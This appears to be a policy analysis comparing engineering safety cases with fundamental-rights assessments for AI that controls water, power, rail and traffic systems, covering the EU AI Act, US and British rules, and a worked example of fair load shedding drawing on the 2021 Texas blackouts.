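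The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust enough. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep its logs. Engineers could reuse much of this material in a safety case. But the provider's documents only have to show that the AI complies with the Act, not that the waterworks is safe. A provider could complete them without knowing whether the shut-off at a particular plant relies on the same probe as the AI.

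### The exemption from rights assessment

Many water and power companies would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as providers of public services, but Article 27 of the AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, exempts AI systems for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III). A city will therefore have to assess the effect on applicants' rights if it uses AI to decide who receives housing benefit, but it won't have to assess who might lose their water if it lets AI run its pumps.

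Article 86, whose wording Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, also excludes systems under point 2. It otherwise entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer uses high-risk AI to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Residents of the hill in the waterworks example might have gained little from this right anyway, because it covers decisions about a particular person, and the pump model makes decisions about pumps. It would have been more useful to a household that an AI had selected for a power cut during a shortage.

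The Act also requires less public disclosure for infrastructure systems. Under Article 49, providers register most other Annex III systems in an EU database that is largely open to the public, but they register infrastructure systems only at national level, so residents may never learn that AI controls their water supply.

They can still complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, if they think someone has broken it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and since July 2026 equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have had to request companies' documents through the same authority. An equality body could ask for the provider's risk analysis of the pump model this way, but it would find no FRIA.

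The exemption is older than the final Act. The European Parliament (2024) proposed the FRIA in amendments it adopted in June 2023. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), Parliament's version covered every area of Annex III except critical infrastructure. The final Act required fewer deployers to carry out a FRIA but kept the exemption, as did the 2026 amendments.

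Neither the Act nor Mantelero's account explains why critical infrastructure is exempt from the rights assessment. Legislators may have assumed that infrastructure mainly threatens people's physical safety, which other laws already protect. That would overlook unequal treatment, such as when the same village always loses power first. Legislators may also have feared that an assessment would show attackers where a network is weak. But Article 27 requires deployers to send their results to an authority and does not require them to publish, so the EU could have kept the results confidential.

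Mantelero argues that data protection impact assessments do not replace the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because in practice they barely cover rights other than data protection. Some people had argued during the drafting of the EU AI Act that these assessments made the FRIA superfluous.

### What Article 9 still demands

Article 9 requires the provider of any high-risk system, including one for infrastructure, to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the Act systematically treats fundamental rights as a public interest alongside health and safety. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

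If the pump model counts as high-risk, its supplier will have to assess whether saving electricity could leave some customers without enough pressure. The supplier could let each waterworks set a higher minimum pressure for certain districts and explain in the instructions when to do so. But a supplier with customers in 50 cities won't know that six people on one hill use dialysis machines at home. The waterworks could find out, but the Act doesn't require it to. Article 9 also limits the supplier's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

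A company that builds its own controller and puts it into service is both provider and deployer. K-water, which develops models from the records of its own plants, would be both if it operated in the EU, and would have to apply Article 9 with full knowledge of its local customers. A waterworks that bought the same model from a supplier would have a lighter duty, even though it would know its customers just as well.

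Article 9 requires the provider to judge whether the risks that remain after it has reduced them are acceptable. Mantelero compares this to the regulation of the chemical industry, where some danger is unavoidable and a high risk may remain if the benefits justify it. He argues that this reasoning cannot extend to a high risk to fundamental rights. The law can allow necessary and proportionate restrictions on rights, but not a simple trade-off between rights and economic benefits. He also notes that cost-effectiveness is not among the Act's criteria for a FRIA or for the provider's conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

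On this view, a supplier couldn't use a saving of £150,000 a year on electricity to justify endangering dialysis patients. The British ALARP test does take cost into account. Mantelero's reading is reasonable, but it is one scholar's interpretation of duties that do not yet apply.

### Why rail follows its own rules

Point 2 covers road traffic but not railways. AI in trains and signalling can be high-risk because EU product law covers rail systems, but almost none of the Act then applies directly. Rail law is in Section B of Annex I, along with the laws on aviation, ships and road vehicles. For products in Section B, the Act provides the test for what is high-risk, some rules on real-world trials, and amendments to the sector's own laws, but Articles 9 and 27 do not apply.

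The EU plans to update the sector laws "in due course" with requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, such as risk management and human oversight. This lets sectors with established approval systems keep them. Under Regulation 2026/1744, for example, the new requirements should not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and procedures.

Until those requirements take effect, the railway that wants a camera model at its level crossing has to follow the common safety method, which has no step for examining rights. A tool like ADA-PMB, which advises German dispatchers on the order of trains, might not be covered by either set of rules. It isn't a road traffic system, and if the interlocking prevents collisions whatever the tool recommends, it may not count as a safety component either. Nobody would then have to check whether its advice keeps delaying trains on the same branch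 line.

In July 2026 the EU moved machinery to Section B as well. The Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, but not its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

### The new dates

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that many national authorities were not ready.

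A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. A company building a chlorine controller today therefore has no harmonised standard to follow for risk management or accuracy.

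If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Under the regulation, putting a single unit on the market in time is enough to qualify the whole model for this exemption. A supplier could therefore sell a chlorine controller to one waterworks in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to others for years without meeting the new requirements. The main limit is that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

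This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning their products. For learned controllers, whether the Act applies will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. A waterworks may need to retrain its model after the river changes, and the law should not discourage it from doing so. But if retraining never counts, a controller sold in 2027 could behave very differently by 2032 and still be exempt from the Act.

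### A narrower safety component

The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, because the EU thought the old one might make too many systems high-risk. A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

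Under the next paragraph, an AI system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, despite the exclusion for efficiency. A chlorine controller that can poison a city's water should therefore count, even if the supplier advertises it as a tool for saving chemicals.

The pump model is a harder case. The supplier intends it to save electricity, and low pressure is only a nuisance to most people. But the model could also stop a dialysis machine and endanger the patient's health. The regulation doesn't specify how many people must be in danger, or whether the danger must follow directly from the failure.

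### Where the draft guidelines draw the line

The Commission tried to answer such questions in its draft guidelines, which are not binding. It published them on May 19, 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball (2026) in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The EU adopted the amended definition about seven weeks later.

Under the draft, a component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. It can do this by detecting danger, identifying parts that need maintenance, preventing or limiting harm, reducing the consequences of an accident, or supervising another safety system. AI that only informs, organises or optimises does not count. The draft gives examples for each sector.

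| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes that may affect safety |
| Water | AI that acts as a pressure sensor, or predicts sewer overflows that affect drinking water | None given |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | AI that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, under human supervision |
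| Gas | None given | AI that predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance, while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | None given | Patrol robots that detect problems but cannot intervene |

The Commission concedes that a faulty imbalance forecast could mislead grid operators and energy traders, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still excludes the forecast because there is no direct link between the system and the potential harm. Yet the anomaly detector, which the Commission includes, also only informs people. The difference seems to be that the detector supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutting down part of the grid.

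Other examples make the distinction less clear. The draft excludes an anomaly detector whose findings a human operator checks, because the detector merely enriches the operator's decision. Elsewhere it says that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, and that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by adding a human. TenneT could cite the first passage to argue that GridOptions, which recommends switching plans to its operators, is not high-risk, and a regulator could cite the second in reply.

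The Act does not cover Swissgrid's autopilot as long as it balances only the Swiss grid. If an EU grid company copied it, the forecast alone would not be high-risk under the draft. But the autopilot also calls up reserve energy, so it resembles the AI that adjusts traffic lights more than the one that studies traffic flow. The company might answer that an automatic reserve would cover any mistake, and under the draft, assessors should take account of a backup that could prevent the harm.

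Under that rule, the waterworks could fit an independent shut-off to its chlorine pump and then argue that the AI is no longer a safety component. This would reward the operator for taking the most useful precaution. But if the AI left the high-risk class, Article 9 would no longer require its supplier to consider fundamental rights, and the shut-off would not protect customers from unequal service.

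The draft guidelines' emphasis on physical integrity is also a poor fit for water supply. Five of the six safety functions in the draft involve protecting the infrastructure itself, but an overdose of chlorine would poison people without damaging the pipes. Read literally, the draft could exclude the chlorine controller, although the amended Act includes any AI whose failure would endanger health. The Act's wording should prevail because the Act is binding and the guidelines are not, but an example about chlorine dosing in the guidelines would remove the doubt.

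Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds a further difficulty by describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. This fits a fire alarm better than a controller, since a waterworks cannot run without something to set the chemical dose. The draft also applies the idea inconsistently. It counts an AI that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, noting that the bridge can be managed without it, but excludes a traffic analysis tool partly because the traffic system can function without it.

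### Designated operators and rights monitors

The draft also makes a system's risk class depend on who uses it. Under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, member states had until July 17, 2026 to designate the operators they consider essential. According to the European Commission, AI is high-risk under point 2 only if one of these "critical entities" uses it. If a city's waterworks has been designated and a small town's has not, the same chlorine controller could be high-risk in the city but not in the town, even though an overdose would be just as dangerous to each person who drank the water.

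This is a narrow reading of the Act, which takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive. That definition covers any facility or system necessary for an essential service and does not mention designation. The Commission's reading gives operators a clear test, but suppliers may not know whether an operator is designated, because governments and operators often keep designations confidential. The draft suggests that a designated operator require a compliant system in its contract without giving the reason. A town that has not been designated could ask for the same.

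Point 2 does not cover AI used as a safety component in nuclear energy production, because other treaties and laws govern nuclear safety. It could still cover AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear power station.

Under the draft, components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as the infringement of rights, also do not count as safety components. If the waterworks used AI to check whether the hill suffered low pressure more often than the valley, that monitor would not be high-risk. This is sensible, since heavy duties might discourage companies from installing one. But the Act covers rights in infrastructure only where there is also a physical danger. If an AI divided power cuts unfairly without endangering anyone's health or property, it would not be high-risk under point 2, and its provider would have no duty under Article 9 to consider fairness.

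The Commission may still change the draft. It extended the consultation deadline from June 23 to July 23, 2026 (compare McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026, with Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of the year. In early December, the May draft was still the latest version.

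### The United States

American federal policy at first treated safety and rights separately. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It defined AI as "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. AI was "rights-impacting" if an agency used its output as a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. AI that controlled safety-critical functions of dams, power grids or water systems was presumed to be safety-impacting.

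For both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, agencies had to assess the impact, test the AI in realistic conditions, arrange an independent evaluation and monitor the results. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for discrimination, consult the people affected and offer a human review of harmful decisions. An agency that used AI to operate a dam might therefore have had to meet only the requirements common to both kinds, even if the water releases repeatedly flooded the same farms.

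In April 2025, memorandum M-25-21 replaced these categories with a single one, "high-impact AI". It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment that includes possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Afterwards it must monitor the system, keep trained people in charge and provide a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and had to stop using high-impact AI that did not meet the requirements, unless an official granted a waiver.

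The agency that runs the dam now has to consider rights as well as safety. More systems therefore receive a rights check, but the check is less demanding because M-25-21 dropped the earlier memorandum's specific duties to test for and reduce unfair differences between groups. Both memoranda apply to federal bodies such as the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, but not to private utilities or city waterworks.

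Those operators must follow the rules of their sector, which mostly apply the same way whether a person or a model is in control. Mandatory reliability standards require the main grid operators to employ certified staff in their control rooms and to manage changes to important computer systems. The standards don't require an argument that a new controller is acceptably safe.

The Environmental Protection Agency limits chlorine in drinking water to 4 milligrams per litre, but as an annual average, which is a weak check on a controller that might overdose for an hour. Where a utility treats river or lake water, the disinfectant entering the pipes may not fall below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess threats to their operations, including their automated systems, every five years. A utility could install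 an AI controller between assessments.

American railway rules come closest to requiring a safety case. Federal rules for computer-based signalling and train control require a railway to prepare a safety plan with a risk assessment. For many products, the railway must show with high confidence that the new system will be no more dangerous than the one it replaces. The Federal Railroad Administration must also approve the safety plan for a positive train control system, which stops a train automatically to prevent certain accidents.

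The most specific American advice on using AI to control infrastructure is voluntary. In December 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical processes. The agencies recommend that operators understand the particular risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear advantage, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely. They also advise against relying on large language models for safety decisions.

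An operator that followed the principles would have much of the evidence for a safety case, including test results and a plan for running without AI. It would have learned little about whether some people get worse service than others, because the principles concern safety and security.

Montana is one of the few states that have legislated directly on this subject. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies when AI controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. After deploying the system, the deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law therefore does not require the deployer to prove anything before the AI takes control.

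### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress. The principles have no legal force of their own, so an operator's duties still depend on its sector.

HSE says health and safety law applies to AI as it does to other technology. It expects organisations to assess the risks when AI affects health and safety, and to reduce them, including those from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. Where an operator already needs an accepted safety case, as on a gas network or an offshore platform, the case would have to cover any safety-related AI, but a waterworks would not have to submit its reasoning to HSE before using the AI.

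The Office for Nuclear Regulation also uses its existing rules. These set goals, so the operator of a nuclear site may propose AI if it can justify it in its safety case. In September 2024 the regulator and its American and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which advises developers to consider both how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. By this reasoning, an AI that suggests a maintenance date needs much less evidence than one that moves control rods.

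Rail safety law has no separate approval route for AI. A company has to manage the risk under the same rules as for other technology. Those rules leave the company to decide whether a change is significant. ORR can inspect how well the company manages the risk.

The energy regulator, Ofgem, comes closest to combining safety with rights. Its guidance on the ethical use of AI, published in May 2025, asks energy companies to aim for safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable results. The guidance is voluntary, but equality law forbids companies to discriminate against disabled customers. Energy and water companies also keep registers of people who need extra help, such as those who use medical equipment at home. A water company could compare its register with a map of predicted pressures before letting AI run the pumps, but no British rule specifically requires that check.

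## What would each assessment find in the same AI system?

When electricity supply falls short, engineers disconnect some customers so that supply can meet the remaining demand and the grid does not collapse. This is called load shedding. If an AI decides who loses power, engineers could write a safety case that looks sound even though the AI keeps cutting off the same people. Rights assessors could also approve the AI despite a fault that might black out a whole city.

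### Two ways to share the same power cuts

Suppose an electricity company serves two districts, Harbour and Parkside, each with 100,000 households and 200,000 people. Once a year it has to disconnect one of them for three hours. Under a fixed policy, its AI cuts off Harbour in nine shortages out of ten. Under an alternating policy, the districts take turns. Each cut causes an average of 0.1 deaths, and half of that risk falls on the 400 people in each district who depend on medical equipment at home. The grid is almost equally stable under both policies. (All figures for this example are illustrative.)

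| Measure | Fixed policy | Alternating policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hours without power in Harbour over ten years | 27 | 15 |
| Hours without power in Parkside over ten years | 3 | 15 |
| Expected deaths in both districts over ten years | 1 | 1 |
| Average resident's annual risk of death in Harbour | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Equipment user's annual risk of death in Harbour | 1 in 8,900 | 1 in 16,000 |

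The fixed policy could arise without anyone intending it. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) explains that algorithms designed to minimise power losses tend to disconnect remote places, because more energy is lost in sending electricity there. If Harbour is at the end of a long line, cutting it off saves slightly more electricity every time than cutting off somewhere closer. Each decision looks reasonable, and someone would have to add them up to see the pattern.

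A safety case that considers only total harm would support both policies, since the expected deaths are the same. The company might prefer the fixed policy because it wastes less electricity.

Rights assessors would object that Harbour goes without power for nine times as long as Parkside. The company could protect the grid just as well by alternating outages between the two, so a small saving in electricity would hardly justify the extra burden on Harbour. The objection would be stronger if Harbour had more disabled or ethnic minority residents, because the policy might then be unlawful discrimination.

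### Do safety regulators look only at totals?

British safety regulation also limits the risk to each person, and HSE's limit for members of the public is an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000. The risk to Harbour's equipment users exceeds that limit under the fixed policy but not under the alternating one. HSE describes such limits as based on equity, meaning that everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection. Engineers preparing a careful safety case would therefore reject the fixed policy too, as long as they calculated the risk to equipment users separately and did not rely on the average for Harbour, which is 1 in 2.2 million.

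But if the same expected deaths were spread over 600 people in Harbour instead of 400, each would face an annual risk of about 1 in 13,300 under the fixed policy, which is within the limit. The company would still have to apply the ALARP test, though this might not help Harbour. Over ten years, alternating would move four cuts to Parkside, preventing 0.4 expected deaths in Harbour and adding 0.4 in Parkside. A cost-benefit analysis would show no net benefit, so it would give the company no reason to alternate, even if doing so were free.

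The limit also covers only the risk of death. It leaves out spoiled food, lost wages and cold evenings, which would affect far more people in Harbour.

### Who lost power in Texas

Real shortages have produced similar inequalities without AI. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations in Texas, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, told utilities to disconnect customers. According to FERC, the US federal energy regulator, the 20,000 megawatts of rolling blackouts were the largest manually controlled load shedding in the country's history. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that each cut was meant to last 45 minutes, but some people lost power for days.

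The utilities could not rotate the cuts properly because too few customers were left to take a turn. Skibell and Lee (2021), in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, explain that a utility usually disconnects a whole circuit, which may serve hundreds of customers. If the circuit also supplies a hospital, everyone on it keeps their power. Suppose these protected circuits carry half of a city's demand. To cut demand by 10%, the utility has to rotate the outage among the other circuits, with each off a fifth of the time. To cut demand by 50%, it has to keep all of them off. An AI with an alternating policy would face the same limit, so both assessments should test it on very large shortages.

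Researchers have found fairly consistent racial differences in who loses power. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah, 2023) estimated outages in census areas, typically with fewer than 2,000 residents, by comparing satellite images of night lights during the storm with those from the previous year. In the areas with the largest minority populations, an average of 33% of people lost power, compared with 18% to 19% in mostly white areas. The satellite passed only once a night and clouds hid many places, but the estimates closely matched the utility's figures for Austin.

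Black households also reported longer outages. *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) analysed a telephone survey of 753 households in eight Texas metropolitan areas. Adjusted for income, housing and other factors, the estimated power outage lasted 58.6 hours for Black households and 34.8 hours for white households. The estimates for piped water outages were 57 and 31.6 hours. The interviews took place five months after the storm, so some people may have misremembered, and only about half of the eligible people contacted completed the survey.

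In *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) used mobile phone activity to estimate outages in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. They identified 106 of the county's 786 census tracts as the worst affected. The median share of Black residents in these tracts was 20%, compared with 12% across the county. Phone activity is an imperfect measure because it also falls when people leave home. Some of the study's other comparisons between racial groups were not statistically significant.

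The evidence on income is mixed. The worst-affected tracts in Harris County had a median household income of $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county. But Shah found that higher income increased the odds of losing power, especially in areas with large minority populations. In Austin, Skibell and Lee found no significant correlation between income and outages, and at least 89% of customers lost power in some wealthy suburbs.

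Protecting hospitals and other critical sites may explain some of the racial gap. On the morning of February 16, between 62% and 77% of customers were without power in two East Austin postcodes that have historically been home to low-income Black and Latino residents, compared with 8% in neighbouring downtown. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that circuits without critical sites tend to serve more low-income residents. Local politicians trace the lack of such sites in East Austin to the city's history of segregation.

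However, Shah found that a critical site in a census area reduced the odds of an outage by only about 16%, too little to account for the statewide gap. Storm damage and old, poorly maintained lines may have contributed, and Shah does not claim to identify the cause. The gap gives a rights assessor good reason to investigate how a utility chooses its circuits, but it does not prove discrimination.

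The size of the gap is uncertain too. An early analysis from The Rockefeller Foundation found that areas with a high share of minorities were more than four times as likely to suffer a blackout as mostly white areas. Shah later put the ratio at 1.5 to 3. Even at the lower figure, an AI model trained to imitate the utilities' past decisions could learn to repeat the pattern.

### What does a fair rota cost?

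The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) sets out how Britain shares power cuts. Each network company divides its unprotected customers into 18 blocks with nearly equal demand and disconnects them in turn, normally for three hours each. If a shortage ends after block K, disconnections in the next shortage start with block L. A company that followed this rule could not impose nine out of ten power cuts on Harbour.

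An AI might be most useful when there is no time to follow such a plan. The code does not cover sudden shortfalls in generation that operators must deal with immediately. A related industry procedure uses the same kind of rota for short emergencies, but it needs at least eight hours' warning. The government asks companies to apply the code's approach in other emergencies where technically feasible, so a company could still have its AI record past cuts and choose the next block.

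Sharing outages equally can cost more. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compares schedules for a set of zones with different demand. Giving every zone the same number of one-hour outages cost 465,640 units, 29% more than the cheapest schedule's 360,210. Researchers call such a difference the "price of fairness", and *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) reviews ways to include it openly when planning local grids. If the company did this, Harbour's residents could see how much it would save by cutting them off more often.

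The tradeoff depends on what the company means by equal. It could give every zone the same number of outages, or disconnect the same amount of power in each. Under the second option, zones with high demand would have fewer outages. Britain largely avoids this choice because its blocks have nearly equal demand, but a company with very unequal districts would have to choose and explain why.

Some engineers try to make load shedding fairer by giving certain customers more weight in the calculation. *Fairly Extreme* (2023) tested this in 9,765 scenarios and found that the weighting moved cuts from high-priority customers to low-priority ones without making the overall distribution fairer. If the company gave extra weight to Harbour's hospital, for example, the AI might cut off a nearby housing estate more often. The study proposes a method that sets a required level of fairness and still allows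 for priorities.

### A fault that endangers everyone

Suppose the company adopts the alternating policy and the rights assessors are satisfied. The AI relies on a single measurement of how much power is missing. If the measurement is too low, the AI disconnects too few customers, the grid's frequency falls and both districts lose power for two days in winter.

Safety engineers would look for this kind of fault and try to estimate how often it would happen. If there were one shortage a year and a bad measurement in one of every 500 shortages, they would expect a city-wide blackout once in 500 years. A blackout that killed 200 people would then average 0.4 deaths a year, four times as many as the planned cuts cause. A long outage can kill that many people. Grineski and colleagues cite an estimate that the Texas outages directly caused 210 deaths.

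Averaged over 400,000 residents, the annual risk of death from the blackout is 1 in a million per person, which HSE would normally consider broadly acceptable. But the blackout would fail HSE's criterion for disasters, which is only a rough guide here and allows an accident that kills 50 or more people no more than once in 5,000 years. Safety engineers therefore need to consider the total number of deaths as well as the risk to each person.

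The engineers could add independent protection, such as relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far. If the relays fail one time in a hundred and do not use the AI's measurement, the expected interval between blackouts rises from 500 years to 50,000.

Rights assessors would recognise the blackout as a very severe threat to the right to life. But a rights assessment has no method of its own for working out how often a measurement will be wrong or whether the relays share a fault with the AI. Comparing the two districts would not help either, because both would lose power together. The assessors would need the engineers' estimate to know whether the company had done enough.

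They could, however, point out that a blackout affecting everyone does not endanger everyone equally. Public health experts told Skibell and Lee that people in poverty often lack generators or money for a hotel, and tend to live in older homes that get cold quickly. The company and the city could prepare by opening heated shelters near these homes, a step they would not identify by calculating failure rates.

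### Medical equipment and private data

The AI can avoid cutting off people who use medical equipment only if it has some data on where they live, which is also data about their health. British network companies already hold much of it in their Priority Services Registers. Northern Powergrid uses its register to help local authorities and emergency services find vulnerable people in a major incident. But National Grid says that households on the register are still included in the power-cut rota.

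Rights assessors might be surprised by who is protected from power cuts under the UK Government's criteria. A site can stay connected if a cut would damage its assets so badly that repairs or replacements would cost at least 10% of their value. A factory might therefore keep its power while someone on a home ventilator loses theirs. The criteria also include serious risks to life that nobody can reasonably mitigate, but registered households stay on the rota for cuts.

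There is a practical reason for leaving them on it. Suppose Harbour has 200 circuits with 500 households each, and its 400 equipment users are scattered at random. Only about 27 circuits would have none. If the AI cut off only those circuits, their households would bear every outage, and disconnecting them might not save enough power. Smart meters could let the company disconnect individual homes, but in 2021 a grid expert told Skibell and Lee that the systems behind such meters could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day.

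The company could reduce the privacy risk by giving the AI the number of equipment users on each circuit instead of their names and diagnoses. It could also keep all health data out of the AI and supply these households with batteries. UK Power Networks' *Power Sharing* says people who depend on electricity for medical reasons often have backup power for several hours. That might cover a three-hour cut but not a two-day blackout.

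Safety engineers would want to know how complete the register is. If 100 of the 400 equipment users have not signed up, the company cannot claim that its plan protects all 400. Some may stay off the register because they do not trust the company with their medical information. Strict limits on who can use the data might persuade them to join, which would make the plan safer as well as more private.

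### Whose traffic light turns green?

The European Commission treats a similar choice in road traffic as a safety matter. Its *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for the EU AI Act, describes a traffic control system that communicates with road users and can give some of them priority over others. The Commission considers the system high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions or gridlock, or delay an ambulance. The page does not discuss whether the system might treat people unfairly even if it worked perfectly.

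Suppose the system gives priority to vehicles that send it data. At one junction, 1,000 drivers each save 20 seconds during the morning, while 100 pedestrians each wait a minute longer. Total waiting time falls by almost four hours, and the number of collisions may not change. Rights assessors would still want to know whether many of the pedestrians are children walking to school or older people who do not drive, because the system would then be shortening the average wait by making those groups wait longer.

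Safety engineers might also object, but because a long wait could become a hazard, since pedestrians who get tired of waiting may cross on red. The engineers would need to watch the crossing to see this, because a simulation in which everyone obeys the lights would miss it.

The supplier of such a system has to consider fundamental rights, but the city that chooses which road users get priority does not need a FRIA, because critical infrastructure is exempt. The city could accept a long wait for pedestrians without checking who would be affected.

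The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the examples are not definitive.

### Who has to prove it, and who is heard?

An operator that needs an accepted safety case has to prove its system is safe enough. But if a rights assessment misses a problem, the people affected usually have to provide some evidence of it themselves. A Harbour resident, for example, would need to know how often each district lost power. In EU discrimination cases, facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the company, but the resident has to find those facts first.

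In Texas, Lee and colleagues asked for detailed outage data and could not obtain it, so they used mobile phone activity instead. The utilities serving San Antonio and Houston told Skibell and Lee that the outages had affected their whole service areas, but declined to provide figures by neighbourhood. In Dallas, the head of the utility Oncor said it had divided the outages roughly evenly between the historically Black south and the historically white north, but the company had no breakdown by postcode. A company that lets an AI choose whom to cut off should record every choice by district and publish the totals, so that residents can check them without satellite data.

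Safety cases tend to involve engineers, operators and regulators, who know how a relay can fail, and rights assessments tend to involve residents, who know what happens in their homes after the power goes off. During the 2021 outages, one Austin resident returned to her flat to find water from a burst pipe upstairs pouring through a light fitting. A safety case that counted only deaths would have missed this damage. But rights assessors do not always consult residents, since the AI Act does not require it for a FRIA. When the British government proposes changes to its power-cut code, it must consult industry groups, network companies and generators, but the code does not list households.

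### Can the company refuse because of the cost?

Cost can count in both assessments, but in different ways. Suppose the company considers giving a £3,000 battery to each of the 800 equipment users in Harbour and Parkside, at a total cost of £2.4 million. Over ten years, the batteries would prevent 0.4 of the 0.5 deaths expected among these people during planned cuts. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 for each death prevented, the benefit is about £906,000. The batteries would therefore cost 2.6 times as much as this benefit.

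Under the ALARP test, the company could refuse to buy them if the disproportion factor were 2, but not if it were 10. An inspector would have a good argument for a high factor, because even under the alternating policy, the equipment users' annual risk of 1 in 16,000 is not far below the limit.

Rights assessors would object to weighing these people's lives against savings for other customers. They would still have to consider cost, because the European Court of Human Rights has said that the duty to protect life must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. For a company with 200,000 customers, £2.4 million is £12 per customer, or £1.20 a year over ten years. It would be hard to call that disproportionate if the alternative was to leave someone's ventilator without power.

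## What evidence can show that a learned controller is safe?

For the most dangerous tasks, operators cannot run a trial long enough to show that a learned controller is safe on its own. They can make a much stronger case by showing that a separate device will prevent harm when the controller fails. A good enough device can shorten the trial from about 3,400 years to about 3.4. But the device must not share the controller's weaknesses, and the case is harder to make where stopping the process is dangerous, as it is on an electricity grid.

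### Why the usual evidence falls short

Engineers check ordinary software against a specification of what it should do for every input. They trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and test the input values at which the software's behaviour should change. They can usually predict what it will do between those values. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why these steps do not work for most learned models.

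A learned controller has no complete specification. If the waterworks' engineers could write down the right chlorine dose for every kind of river water, they could program those doses directly instead of training a model. The training data takes the place of the specification, so the controller may behave badly in conditions the data doesn't cover. Testing selected values cannot rule this out, because a model can behave well on two similar inputs and badly on one between them.

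Repairs to a learned model are also less predictable. An engineer who fixes a fault in ordinary software can usually show that the fix did not affect anything else. Fixing a learned model means changing its data or training, and the new model may behave differently on any input, including those the old one handled well. Even the order of the training data can affect how the model behaves. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested, and each retrained version needs new evidence.

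The controller's surroundings also change, which engineers call drift. Probes age, and farms upstream change their crops and fertilisers. A learned controller tends to work best in the conditions most common in its training data, so its performance can decline even while every reading stays within the permitted range.

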